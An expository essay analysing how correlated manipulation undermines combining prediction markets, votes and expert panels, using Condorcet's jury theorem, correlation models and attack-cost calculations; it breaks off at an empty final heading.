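# Correlated manipulation and the case for combining markets, votes and expert panels

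## Markets, votes and expert panels, and how their verdicts are combined

Organisations often have to decide questions when the relevant knowledge is scattered among many people. They can gather that knowledge through a vote, a panel of experts, or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. Some proposals for better collective decisions combine several of these methods so that one can catch another's errors. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a review by the think tank Institute for Progress, compared experts, statistical models, skilled amateur forecasters and markets as sources of predictions for governments, and judged that combinations were probably best.

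A channel is any mechanism whose verdict goes into a combined decision, and the combining rule is the procedure that turns the channels' verdicts into one. Manipulation is a deliberate attempt to move a channel's verdict away from what its honest participants would produce. A coalition is one actor, or several acting together, seeking the same false or harmful verdict. Correlated manipulation occurs when one coalition manipulates several channels, so that they fail together.

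Take an organisation that must accept or reject a proposal to spend much of its reserves on a new project. It consults a prediction market, a vote of its members and a panel of experts.

### Prediction markets

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if an event happens and nothing otherwise. In the organisation's market, a contract might pay if the project recovers its cost within two years. A price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 30%, as Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Crowd Prediction Systems*. Anyone who thinks the chance is 50% expects to gain 20 cents on each contract bought at that price, and their buying pushes the price up. The organisation could treat any price above 50 cents as a verdict in favour.

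Some markets match buyers with sellers. Others use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes one that holds a reserve of "yes" shares and a reserve of "no" shares. The price of a yes share is the number of no shares divided by the total, and the product of the two reserves must be the same after every trade. Suppose the program holds 100 of each, so the price is 50 cents. When a trader pays $10, the program adds 10 shares to each reserve, then hands over yes shares until the product is back at 10,000. The trader receives about 19 shares, and the price rises to about 55 cents.

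A manipulator can make the same purchase. Someone who knows that the project has only a 20% chance of success, but wants the organisation to accept it, can pay $10 for shares worth about $4 in expectation. They expect to lose $6, but the purchase raises the price. Other traders can then profit by betting against the inflated price. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, these bets bring the price back down, though not always fully, because some traders treat the price as evidence and revise their beliefs towards it. The Institute for Progress holds that markets resist manipulation, provided they contain more money than the attacker is willing to spend.

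Settlement is the step that declares the outcome and pays the winners. An automatic data feed can settle some contracts, but others need someone to read the rules and weigh the evidence. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of arranging this. The exchange Kalshi decides outcomes itself. Its competitor Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which anyone may propose an outcome and put down a bond. The proposal stands unless somebody challenges it, in which case people who have staked UMA's digital token decide the outcome by a final vote. A market's payout can therefore depend on a vote, so markets and votes may be connected even when they look separate.

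Instead of trading at a loss, an attacker can manipulate how a contract settles. Once the true outcome is clear, shares in the losing side cost almost nothing, so an attacker can buy them, push the settlement towards the false outcome and redeem them at full value. Where a contract settles on a financial price, moving that price briefly may be enough. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied a Polymarket contract that paid out if Bitcoin rose over five minutes. After the contract's launch, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds before each close, and part of the resulting price movement reversed soon afterwards. The study classed the tenth of cycles with the most unusual late flow as manipulated. In those cycles, a side that the market had rated at 90% or more lost 34% of the time when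 a late push ran against it, compared with 1% in normal cycles.

This evidence is indirect, since Dai and colleagues identified the likely manipulators by their profits and could not observe their intentions. But hedging is a poor explanation for the large trades, because the contracts were nearly decided and left little to hedge. The pattern also largely disappeared after Polymarket began to settle the contract on a 60-second average price. Such manipulation can also distort the forecast that an organisation takes from a market. Traders value a contract by what they expect it to pay, so if they expect a false settlement, the price will reflect that settlement.

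### Votes

In a vote, members accept or reject a proposal, and the larger side wins. Most clubs give one vote per member, and most companies one per share. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose rules run as software on a blockchain, mostly hold token votes, in which each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's holdings of a tradable digital token.

The simplest way to manipulate a vote is to buy it. *Coalition Tactics* (2026), a study of parliamentary elections, defines the briber's problem formally. Changing each voter's preferences has a cost, and the problem is to determine whether a briber with a fixed budget can afford a set of changes that achieves their objective. If 101 members would reject a proposal by 60 to 41, the briber can reverse the result by changing only ten votes.

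Low turnout makes the number even smaller. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token vote in which half the voters stay away and the small holders who take part favour a proposal by two to one. Large holders with just 12.6% of all tokens can defeat it. The arithmetic works if half of all tokens are not voted. The small holders then cast 37.4% of all tokens, about 24.9% for and 12.5% against, and the large holders bring the total against to 25.1%. This requires no bribery, although the paper notes that marketplaces for buying DAO votes already exist.

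Whether a bribe works also depends on what the briber can check. DAO votes are usually public, so a briber can see whether a voter voted as agreed. *B-Privacy* (2025) models the opposite case, in which voters cannot prove how they voted. The briber can still make payment depend on the overall result, but any single voter may accept the offer and vote as they would have without it.

### Expert panels

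An expert panel is a group of people the organisation selects for their knowledge or track record. Each member studies the proposal and gives an opinion, and the panel's verdict is the majority opinion or an average. If one member puts the chance of success at 40% and another at 10%, the simple average is 25%.

Bribing a panel works much like bribing voters, but there are fewer people to pay. When the verdict depends on the average of the members' reports, bribing one member can be enough. If all five members of a panel would honestly report 60%, but one takes a bribe to report 0%, the average falls to 48% and the verdict changes.

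Selection is a subtler way to manipulate a panel, because every member can be honest. Someone who chooses the panel and already knows the candidates' views can pick people who will sincerely reach the wanted conclusion. An organisation that gave up selection to avoid this would lose much of what makes a panel accurate. Atanasov and colleagues found that small crowds of forecasters with the best records beat larger, less select crowds, both in markets and in polls.

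Experts may also shade their opinions without being paid to. The Institute for Progress gives the example of science funding departments, which may have institutional reasons to present a rosy picture of their funding bets. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson goes further and argues that experts with power over policy might serve their own interests, and would soon cease to be the relevant experts anyway.

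### Futarchy

Hanson proposes futarchy, a system that uses prediction markets to choose policies. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it. A proposal would become law when market prices clearly indicate that it would increase expected welfare.

The estimate comes from comparing two markets, one on welfare if the proposal passes and one on welfare if it does not. Hanson suggests using "called-off bets" for this, so that once the decision is made, bets on the option not chosen are void. In the organisation above, members might vote to judge the project by the size of the reserves in two years' time. If the markets predict $12 million after acceptance and $11 million after rejection, the organisation accepts the project. Weidener and Shilina, in *Futarchy in decentralized science*, write that futarchy differs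 from an ordinary prediction market in this last step, because it also acts on the forecast.

In futarchy, a vote sets the goal and a market picks the means, so they don't give independent answers to the same question. A post from the research organisation Rethink Priorities argues that an official measure of welfare would invite corruption, such as bribing the pollsters who collect the data, and that market prices would give more weight to the beliefs of richer traders. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm on certain markets used to make decisions as well as predictions: a fully informed trader with no interest in the decision itself may still profit from manipulating the market so that a worse option wins.

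### Error, manipulation and shared mistakes

Calling a verdict wrong assumes that there is a right one. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind the mathematics of majority decisions. The right verdict here is to accept the proposal if it would leave the organisation better off on whatever measure its members have chosen, and to reject it otherwise. Combining verdicts will not remove disagreements about the measure itself.

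Errors are usually honest. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) based their theory of organisations on such errors, arguing that organisations may perform badly because of human fallibility as well as bad intentions. In market settlement, Liu and colleagues separate benign errors, such as misreading the rules in good faith, from attempts to induce a false result. More than half of the challenges in their data arose because someone had proposed an outcome too early.

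Several channels can also make the same mistake without anyone intending it. If traders, members and panellists all read the same faulty poll, it becomes the common cause of their errors. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the members of many expert panels judge from a single body of evidence, so they are all misled if that evidence is misleading.

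In practice it can be hard to tell a shared mistake from manipulation. In 2025 the blockchain project Optimism ran a futarchy contest alongside its usual council of reviewers. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, the market and the council each chose five of the same 22 projects for grants meant to increase the value deposited on a group of related networks. They agreed on two, including Rocket Pool, which the market ranked first and the council second. Rocket Pool's deposits, as the contest measured them, stayed at zero. Optimism attributes this to an apparent confusion between deposits of a token that Rocket Pool issues and deposits in Rocket Pool itself, which would make this a shared mistake. But Optimism also warns that the contest may have given projects a reason to game the forecasts, and because the market used play money, traders could inflate forecasts without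 losing real money. Confusion seems more likely because it would also explain the council's ranking, but the agreement between the market and the council is not enough to rule out manipulation.

### Four ways to combine verdicts

Averaging the verdicts requires each channel to report the same quantity. Suppose the market price implies an 80% chance that the project will succeed, the panel's estimate is 45%, and the members' mean estimate is 40%. The average is 55%, and the organisation accepts. A vote with 40% of members in favour does not imply a 40% chance of success, so the members would have to submit probability estimates, not just ballots.

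When a majority of channels decides, each channel counts once, for or against, however strong its verdict. With the same figures, the panel and the members oppose the proposal and only the market supports it, so the organisation rejects it.

Approval by all is stricter, since a single channel can block the proposal. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) gives the example of two people who each have a 50% chance of approving a project. If they decide independently, the project passes 25% of the time when both must approve and 75% of the time when either can approve it alone. Sah and Stiglitz give the general case, in which each evaluator approves a project with probability p. The chance of acceptance is p² when both must approve and p(2 − p) when one approval is enough. Requiring both means that fewer bad projects are accepted, but more good ones are rejected.

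Whether it is worse to accept a bad proposal or reject a good one depends on the proposals. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) show in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that a simple majority is the best rule when evaluators are equally prone to both errors and a project picked at random would on average break even. A stricter requirement is better when the losses from bad projects would outweigh the gains from good ones and evaluators are more likely to accept a bad project than to reject a good one. Their models concern individual evaluators, but the same reasoning applies to whole channels.

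The remaining rule is for one channel to review another. In the hierarchies that Sah and Stiglitz study, a higher level sees only what the lower level has approved. A project still needs every level's approval, as it does under approval by all, but the organisation skips the second evaluation when the first ends in rejection. Review can also come after the decision, when somebody disputes it. In the settlement system that Liu and colleagues propose, anyone who thinks the result of a vote is wrong can post a bond to appeal to a more trusted reviewer. The reviewer can correct a mistake in either direction and penalise those who voted for it, but only if somebody appeals.

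An organisation may also assign each question to the channel with the most relevant expertise instead of combining verdicts. In the model in *Organizational Decision Making*, such delegation works best when expertise is diverse and the organisation can tell accurately who has it. Otherwise, voting or averaging may do better.

### The running example

Suppose each of the organisation's three channels, used alone and without manipulation, gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, the error rate is the same for good and bad proposals, so each channel rejects one good proposal in ten and accepts one bad proposal in ten.

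The argument for combining markets, votes and expert panels is that this is safer than relying on any one of them, because when one is wrong the others will usually be right. The objection is that a coalition can manipulate all three at once and make them wrong together.

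## Why combining reduces error, and what dependence does to the proof

The mathematical case for combining fallible judgements goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes. The theorem is usually stated in terms of jurors, but it also applies to channels, because a channel's verdict on a proposal is either right or wrong, as a juror's is.

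### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and the majority wins. Condorcet's jury theorem makes two assumptions. The competence assumption is that every voter has the same probability p of being right, and that p is greater than ½. The independence assumption is that whether one voter is right doesn't affect the probability that another is. If both hold, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as it grows.

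With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The sum exceeds p by p(1 − p)(2p − 1). This is positive whenever p is above ½, so a majority of three is more likely to be right than a single voter.

As Kaniovski (2008) explains in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, the usual proof for larger groups adds two voters at a time. The newcomers can change the result only if the existing group is split by one vote and both side with the minority. They may then overturn a correct verdict or correct a wrong one. A one-vote lead for the right answer is p/(1 − p) times as likely as a one-vote lead for the wrong answer, so there are more correct verdicts to overturn. But the newcomers are (p/(1 − p))² times as likely to be both right as both wrong, so they fix wrong verdicts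 more often than they overturn correct ones.

As a group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes gets close to p, which is above one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would reach a wrong majority verdict only about once in eight billion decisions. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the assumptions, because real electorates are far from infallible.

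Independence here should mean conditional independence: given the true answer, an error by one channel does not change the probability that another errs. Good channels will often agree because they all track the truth, which is harmless. Errors can also coincide because one kind of proposal is harder to judge. If bad proposals are harder to recognise, for example, a mistake by the panel makes it more likely that the proposal is bad, and therefore that the market is mistaken too. Conditioning on the true answer removes this link.

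The requirement that all voters be equally competent also matters. Suppose the market errs 1% of the time while the vote and the panel each err 10% of the time, all independently. A majority of the three errs about 1.2% of the time, so the organisation would do slightly better by following the market alone. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that when errors are independent, the best rule gives each voter a weight that depends on competence.

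The proof also tacitly assumes that people vote for what they believe. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, cites a result by McLennan that limits the damage from strategic voting: the voting strategies that give a group its best chance of being right are also an equilibrium, so nobody gains by departing from them. But this result assumes that all voters want the group to be right, so it doesn't cover someone who has taken a bribe.

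### The running example under a joint attack

The organisation's three channels each give the wrong verdict 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of decisions, and exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%. The majority verdict is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single channel.

If each channel still fails 10% of the time, but half of those failures come from a coalition that attacks all three channels at once and always succeeds, the attack occurs in 5% of decisions. In the other 95%, each channel fails independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its total failure rate at 10%. Independent failures produce a wrong majority in about 0.8% of decisions and the attack adds 5%, so the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time. All three channels are wrong together in about 5% of decisions, fifty times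 the earlier figure. The organisation could not discover this by testing its channels one at a time, since each has the same failure rate as before.

Adding channels does not help much either:

| Number of channels | Majority wrong if all failures are independent | Majority wrong if half of failures come from a joint attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.1% |
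| 7 | 0.27% | 5.02% |
| No limit | 0% | 5% |

The 5% floor depends on the attack reaching every channel the organisation adds. If the coalition could reach only three of seven channels, the majority would still be right whenever the other four were.

When all three channels must approve a proposal, the joint attack raises the chance that a bad one passes from 0.1%, the rate with independent failures, to 5%. But it lowers the chance that a good one is rejected from 27% to about 19%, because the channels' errors now fall on the same decisions instead of being spread over many. Kaniovski's examples show the same effect in juries that need more than a simple majority, and other work uses it to choose voting quotas that withstand correlation.

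A joint attack also changes how much confidence a unanimous verdict deserves. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows that when votes are independent, a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d). For the organisation's channels, with p = 0.9, a two-to-one verdict is right 90% of the time and a unanimous one 99.9% of the time. When a joint attack is possible, a unanimous verdict is wrong about 5.8% of the time and a two-to-one verdict about 5.3% of the time. The unanimous verdict is slightly less reliable because, in this example, the channels can disagree only when there has been no attack.

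### Correlated noise and a common push

When the combining rule is an average, the size of each channel's error matters as well as its direction. Suppose that each channel's estimate differs from the truth by a random error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two channels have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n errors is made up of n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

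σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

Investors know this as the formula for the risk of a portfolio divided equally among n assets. As n grows, the variance falls towards a floor of ρσ², which is zero if there is no correlation.

If each channel's estimate of the project's chance of success has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, averaging three channels with independent errors reduces this to 5.8 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three channels reduces it only to 8.2 points, and no number of channels can bring it below 7.1 points, the level two independent channels would reach. In general, averaging an unlimited number of channels with correlation ρ reduces error only as much as averaging 1/ρ independent ones. AI models can share errors too, and *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* cites a 2026 paper on panels of AI judges called *Nine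 judges, two effective votes*.

All of this concerns noise, which is as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it, whereas a coalition pushes in one direction. If it adds the same amount b to every channel's estimate, the average equals the truth, plus b, plus the average of the noise. The expected squared error is b² + σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ], so adding channels reduces the noise term but leaves b² unchanged. Dietrich and Spiekermann make a similar point about the theorem that an average of many estimates converges on the truth. Its proof requires estimates that are independent, equally distributed and correct in expectation. One can relax the first two conditions considerably, but not the last.

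When manipulation affects every channel, adding channels can make a wrong verdict more likely. Suppose the project's true chance of success is 40%, so the organisation should reject it, and the channels have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. Without manipulation, one channel's estimate is above 50% about 16% of the time, an average of three is above it 4% of the time, and an average of nine 0.1% of the time. If a coalition raises every estimate by 15 points, the estimates centre on 55%, and the verdict is wrong 69% of the time with one channel, 81% with three and 93% with nine. Averaging reduces the independent errors but not the shared shift, so the average is less likely to fall below 50% by chance.

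Averaging protects the organisation if the coalition can reach only one channel. To raise the average of three channels by 15 points, the coalition would have to move that one channel by 45 points. The protection comes from the channels the coalition cannot reach, and it disappears if all three channels move together.

### How much correlation a majority can withstand

Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusions do not require complete independence. According to Kaniovski, Ladha found that both parts of the theorem still hold if the average correlation between votes stays below an upper bound, and that larger juries can tolerate less correlation. When dependence between groups is negative, one group tends to be right when another is wrong, so their errors cancel. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) adds that in Ladha's analysis such dependence can improve a majority's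 accuracy, even when some voters are poorly informed.

A bound of this kind can be derived from the portfolio formula. If each vote scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the share of correct votes has mean p and variance p(1 − p)[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ], and the majority errs only when this share falls below ½. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a quantity with a given variance can fall a given distance below its mean. It guarantees that a very large group does at least as well as one voter if ρ is below (1 − 1/(2p))². This limit is about 0.08 for p = 0.7 and about 0.20 for p = 0.9.

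A group can exceed this limit and still do well. In the joint attack above, the correlation between any two channels' errors is about 0.47, yet a majority errs less often than a single channel. This is possible because pairwise correlations don't determine how often three or more voters err together. Kaniovski considers three jurors who are each right 75% of the time. If their votes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If every pair has a correlation of 0.2, the majority may be right as little as 70% of the time (worse than one juror) or as much as 90% (better than three independent jurors).

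In the worst case, exactly two jurors are wrong in 30% of decisions, and the three are never all wrong together. In the best case, jurors err either alone or all together. One wrong juror doesn't change the majority's decision, and once two are wrong, it makes no difference whether the third is too.

The worst case for the organisation is also the one a coalition would want, because it needs only two of the three channels and any effort spent on the third is wasted. Suppose all of the channels' failures came from attacks on exactly two of them, with each of the three possible pairs attacked in 5% of decisions. Each channel would still fail 10% of the time, and the correlation between any two would be 0.44, slightly lower than in the attack on all three channels. But the majority would be wrong in 15% of decisions, so the organisation would do better to rely on a single channel.

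### Opinion leaders

Correlation measures how strongly votes move together but doesn't explain why they do. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, studied models of dependence that apply to juries and to machines that work as long as most of their components do. One of these models, now standard in work on jury theorems, has an opinion leader. Each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgement. The leader has probability p of being right, as does each voter.

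When the leader is right, copying can only help. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if they do not copy and their own judgement is correct, which has probability (1 − π)p. A large majority can overrule a mistaken leader if this is greater than ½. Rearranging (1 − π)p > ½ gives

π < 1 − 1/(2p)

For p = 0.7 the threshold is 1 − 1/1.4, or about 29%. If voters copy the leader 25% of the time, each is right with probability 0.525 when the leader is wrong, and the majority of a large enough group will almost always be right. If they copy 30% of the time, the probability is 0.49, and the majority of a large group will almost always make the leader's mistake. The majority's accuracy then falls to 70%, the same as the leader's.

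*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) expresses this model in terms of ordinary correlation. Two votes are linked only if both voters copy the leader, which happens with probability π². When the leader and the voters are equally competent, the correlation between any two votes therefore equals π². The threshold of 29% becomes a correlation of about 0.08, the same limit that Cantelli's inequality gave. In this model, a correlation of 0.09 is enough to undo the benefit of a large crowd, though someone who measured it might well consider it negligible.

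Karge also covers a leader who is more or less competent than the voters. If the leader is right with probability p̂, the covariance between two votes is π²p̂(1 − p̂), whatever the voters' own competence. If a coalition controls the leader and always has the leader endorse the false answer, p̂ is zero, and so is the covariance given the true answer. With p = 0.7 and π = 0.3, each voter is then right 49% of the time, and the majority in a large group is almost always wrong, even though the votes are uncorrelated. Like the common push in the previous example, the leader's endorsement makes each vote less likely to be right, but it doesn't make the votes vary together because it never changes.

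Pivato notes that David Estlund found conditions under which opinion leaders make majorities more reliable. A leader could do this by knowing more than the voters. A market price can influence decisions in the same way if members and panellists look it up before they decide.

### Common causes

Channels can make dependent errors even when they don't influence one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks its economic advisers, late in 2007, whether a recession is imminent. The advisers are not allowed to communicate, and the government adopts the majority view. If all of them read bank balance sheets that look healthier than they are, or rely on the same mistaken theory of how financial assets move together, most of them will be wrong together. Such common causes link the advisers' errors, and even weather that gives everybody a headache would be one.

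The links between advisers' errors disappear if one holds their common causes fixed. Among decisions with the same misleading balance sheets, knowing that one adviser erred doesn't help predict whether another did. This preserves the independence assumption but may violate the competence assumption, because an adviser who is right on most questions may still be wrong more often than not on questions where the evidence misleads. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that people who defend the theorem often change the meaning of probability partway through. They justify competence by considering a whole class of decisions, most of which are not misleading, but then justify independence by considering one decision with its particular evidence and circumstances.

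An observer also can't simply check whether voters are competent on the decision at hand. Evidence is misleading if it points away from the truth, so one must already know the right answer to tell whether it misleads. An organisation faces the same problem when it tries to tell whether its channels are under attack. If the market, the vote and the expert panel all favour a project, the project may be good, or a coalition may have influenced all three.

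Dietrich and Spiekermann show how much this can matter. Suppose half of all problems are easy and half are difficult, and each voter is right 99% of the time on easy problems and 49% of the time on difficult ones. A single voter is then right 74% of the time on average. The majority in a very large group will be right on nearly every easy problem and wrong on nearly every difficult one, so it will be right only half the time, and the organisation would do better to ask one person.

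They then prove a theorem with weaker assumptions. Votes need to be independent only given their common causes, and competence may sometimes fall below ½, provided that each level above ½ is at least as likely as the level equally far below it (60% at least as likely as 40%, for instance). Larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their accuracy rises only to the share of problems that are easy, plus half the share on which voters do no better or worse than chance. If economic advisers face easy problems 80% of the time and difficult ones 20%, their majority can approach but never exceed 80% accuracy.

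The 5% floor in the running example has the same explanation. The attacked decisions are the difficult ones. As the number of channels grows, the majority becomes right on all the other decisions but stays wrong on these.

### What survives

None of these authors concludes that combining judgements is useless. In a later paper, Ladha treated votes as interchangeable, meaning that an observer has no reason to distinguish one voter from another. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* reports that in this setting a majority still beats an individual under broad conditions, although its advantage shrinks as correlation rises and its accuracy need not approach certainty. Dietrich and Spiekermann likewise drop the claim that large groups are infallible but still hold that they are better than small ones.

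Pivato is more optimistic. He proves that a suitable voting rule will still converge on the right answer in a large population if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. This condition allows strong links between some people, and it can hold in a social network that is not too densely connected or after public discussion in which nobody has too much influence. But it excludes a single coalition that reaches everyone. The result also concerns very large numbers of voters, while an organisation with three channels has only three pairs of channels, so it cannot rely on thousands of weak links to dilute a strong one.

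A result by Guillermo Owen, which Pivato also reviews, is closer to the organisation's situation. When voters fall into groups whose members make similar errors, taking a majority within each group and then a majority of the groups can be more accurate than counting everyone together. This supports giving each channel one verdict, so that a large channel whose members share a mistake cannot outvote the rest by size alone. However, a coalition may then need fewer people to control the outcome. It needs 14 of 27 voters in a single pool, but only ten (five in each of two groups) if the same voters form three groups of nine.

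There is also a case for letting voters talk to each other, even though talking makes their errors more alike. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that discussion usually improves people's judgement because it gives each of them more of the available evidence. They accept that it can also spread misleading evidence or start a cascade of bad opinions. Keeping the organisation's channels apart therefore has a drawback, because a panel that may not look at the market price cannot learn from it, even though this also protects the panel from being misled by the price.

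### Measuring correlation before an attack

An organisation can measure how often its channels' errors coincide by recording their verdicts and comparing them with the truth once it is known. This is a sensible way to assess honest errors if the record is long enough and future decisions resemble past ones, but it can be badly misleading about manipulation.

Dietrich's distinction between one decision and a class of decisions helps explain why. Within a single attacked decision, the coalition's manipulation is a bias. Across a mixture of attacked and unattacked decisions, the same manipulation appears as correlation, because the channels' errors rise together whenever the coalition acts. A quiet period contains no attacks, so neither the bias nor the correlation can be measured then.

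In the earlier case, three channels have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a coalition can raise every estimate by 15 points. In a period without attacks, the correlation between channels is zero. If the coalition attacks 5% of decisions at random, the correlation over the whole record is still only about 0.10. But when it attacks a decision on a project with a 40% chance of success, the average gives the wrong verdict 81% of the time. Even a record that includes attacks can therefore make the danger look small, because it averages a few very bad decisions with many ordinary ones.

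A short record may contain no attacks. If attacks hit 5% of decisions at random, a run of 20 decisions has a 36% chance of including none. A longer record would solve this problem if attacks were random, but a coalition chooses when to attack, and it has most reason to attack when a false verdict is worth most. Suppose an organisation makes 100 decisions, 95 about grants of $10,000 and five about grants of $1 million. A coalition that attacks only the five large grants interferes with 5% of the decisions but 84% of the money. Even if errors on the 95 small grants were perfectly independent, we would learn almost nothing from them about the large ones.

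If the organisation's channels perform well on small grants, it may start to trust them with larger sums, which gives a coalition a new reason to attack. To judge the danger to a large decision, the organisation would need to compare what a coalition would gain from a false verdict with the cost of attacking enough of the channels at once.

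## What it costs one coalition to attack several channels

The attack cost of a channel is what a coalition must spend or put at risk to change that channel's verdict. In a vote this may be the price of bribes, and in a market it is mainly the money lost on bad trades. A coalition that cares only about money will attack if its prize, the gain from a false final verdict, exceeds the cost of changing as many verdicts as the combining rule requires. In the earlier calculations the joint attack cost nothing and always succeeded, so adding channels could not stop it. If attacks cost money, extra channels may deter a coalition from attacking.

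### When costs add

Suppose a coalition would gain $60,000 if the organisation accepted a bad project. Manipulating the market costs $50,000, the vote $30,000 and the panel $40,000. If one channel decided alone, the coalition would make a profit of $10,000 by attacking the market, $30,000 by attacking the vote or $20,000 by attacking the panel. If a majority of the three channels decides, the coalition must manipulate two of them. The cheapest pair, the vote and the panel, costs $70,000, so no attack would be profitable.

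The case for combining channels is strongest when the costs of manipulating them simply add. If each of n channels costs c to manipulate, a coalition must then spend c(n + 1)/2 to win a majority (for odd n), or cn when every channel must approve. Adding enough channels would therefore make the attack unprofitable, whatever the prize.

Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, work out such costs for price oracles, programs that report the price of a cryptocurrency token by combining quotes from several trading pools. Lending platforms rely on these prices to decide when to sell a borrower's collateral, so a false price can be worth a lot to somebody. Each pool works like the automated market maker described earlier, with money and tokens as its two reserves. If a pool holds y dollars and an attacker multiplies its price by r, the attacker loses

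y(√r + 1/√r − 2)

when one values the tokens at their true price. To double the price in a pool that holds $100,000, the attacker pays in about $41,400 and receives tokens worth about $29,300, a loss of about $12,100. The attacker therefore needs much more capital than they expect to lose.

When the pools are independent, these losses add. If the oracle reports a weighted median of the pools' prices, an attacker who wants to raise the reported price must move pools that carry at least half the weight, and will choose the cheapest such set. This is the same calculation as finding the cheapest pair of channels.

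Müller and colleagues prove that a weighted median is hardest to manipulate when each pool's weight is proportional to its reserves. With any other weights, some pools have more influence than their reserves justify, and an attacker can start with those. An organisation could similarly weight its channels by how much each costs to manipulate. Suppose the market costs 100 to manipulate, and the vote and panel cost 10 each. With equal weights, a coalition can control a majority for 20. With weights proportional to cost, the market has 83% of the weight and the attack costs 100, but the market then decides alone. A channel that is expensive to manipulate can still be inaccurate, and the vote and panel could no longer correct the market's honest errors.

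A small distortion of an average costs more than the same distortion of a median, because the cheapest way to produce it is to move every pool a little. For very large distortions of an average, it can be cheaper to push a single pool to an extreme price. Trimmed averages address this weakness by discarding extreme values.

Links between channels sometimes make manipulation harder. If traders can move freely between pools, they will buy the token where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive until the prices match. An attacker then has to move the price in every pool, and Müller and colleagues find that the cost depends only on the pools' combined reserves. If the pools are separate and their prices are combined by weighted median, the attacker might need to move only pools holding about half of those reserves. An organisation can't expect the same protection for its own channels, because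 nobody can make money by trading a panel's opinion against the result of a vote.

Requiring all three channels to approve a project makes it harder to force a bad project through than under majority rule, but easier to block a good one. If the costs add, forcing a bad project through all three channels costs 120, while a rival can block a good project by manipulating only the vote, for 30. Under majority rule, both attacks cost 70.

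### When costs are shared

These sums assume that money spent on one channel buys nothing in another. But if the people the coalition would bribe to win the vote also sit on the panel, one payment can buy both a ballot and an expert opinion. If manipulating the vote and panel together costs 45 instead of 70, the coalition can win a majority of the channels and make a profit of 15. The organisation could respond by requiring all three channels to approve. The attack would then cost 95 (45 for the vote and panel and 50 for the market), again more than the prize.

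A bribe has to cover only what the recipient expects to lose by taking it, which may be far less than the harm to everyone. Suppose a bad project would cost each of 101 members $200, and each member thinks there is a 2% chance that their ballot will decide the result. Voting for the project then costs a member $4 in expectation, so a $10 bribe is enough. The coalition could buy 51 ballots for $510 and cause a loss of $20,200. A panellist may ask for more, because a bad opinion can damage an expert's reputation. But someone who has already sold their ballot may want little extra to repeat that view on the panel, and the coalition has to find and persuade them only once.

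Legislatures offer some evidence on whether a second approval makes a decision more expensive to buy. *Government Corruption and Legislative Procedures* (Testa, 2003) models a firm that wants a public project built at an inflated cost. Voters will remove a legislator who agrees to this, so the firm must compensate the legislator for losing office, and a second chamber adds more legislators to compensate. In the model, a second chamber makes lobbying harder if the two chambers have equal power to propose policies and want the same kind of policy, but not necessarily if their preferences differ. It makes no difference in one example where the existing policy already suits the lobby. As in the organisation, extra approvals do little against someone who wants to prevent a change.

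Cross-country data are consistent with this. Testa (2010), in *Bicameralism and corruption*, studied 35 democracies between 1996 and 2004. A second chamber was associated with better accountability when one party controlled both chambers and the parties were far apart politically, but with worse accountability when different parties controlled the chambers. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence of cause, since countries with two chambers differ from others in many ways. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that groups are independent because they appear to be opposed. The cost of bribing them depends on how much each person would have to be paid and whether paying one lowers the price of another.

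### One stake behind several votes

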